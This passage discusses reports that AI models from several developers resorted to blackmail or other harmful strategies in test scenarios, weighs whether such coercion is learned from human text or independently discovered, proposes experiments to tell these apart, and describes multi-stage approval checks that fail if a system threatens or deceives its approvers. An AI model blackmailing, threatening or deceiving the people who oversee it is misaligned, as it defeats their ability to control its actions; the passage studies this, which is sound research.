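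They report that models from several developers resorted to blackmail or other harmful strategies in these scenarios. This adds little evidence that the behaviour is unavoidable, because those models learned from much of the same writing. A better test would be to train systems from scratch, without any human text, on bargaining games in which one side can harm the other. If they learned to threaten, convergence would become a serious explanation. Researchers could also pretrain a language model on text with as little coercion as possible and place it in the same scenarios. If it made far fewer threats than an ordinary model, the ordinary model probably learned to threaten from human text. Both results could occur, since people may have written about threats for the same reason that other systems would discover them.

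Some of the measures that Sornette and colleagues recommend can restrain an AI system whether it learned coercion from people or discovered it independently. They want delays and several stages of approval before a system makes a decision with large or irreversible effects, as already happens in aviation and in the control of nuclear weapons. These checks work only if the system can't threaten or deceive the people who give the approval.
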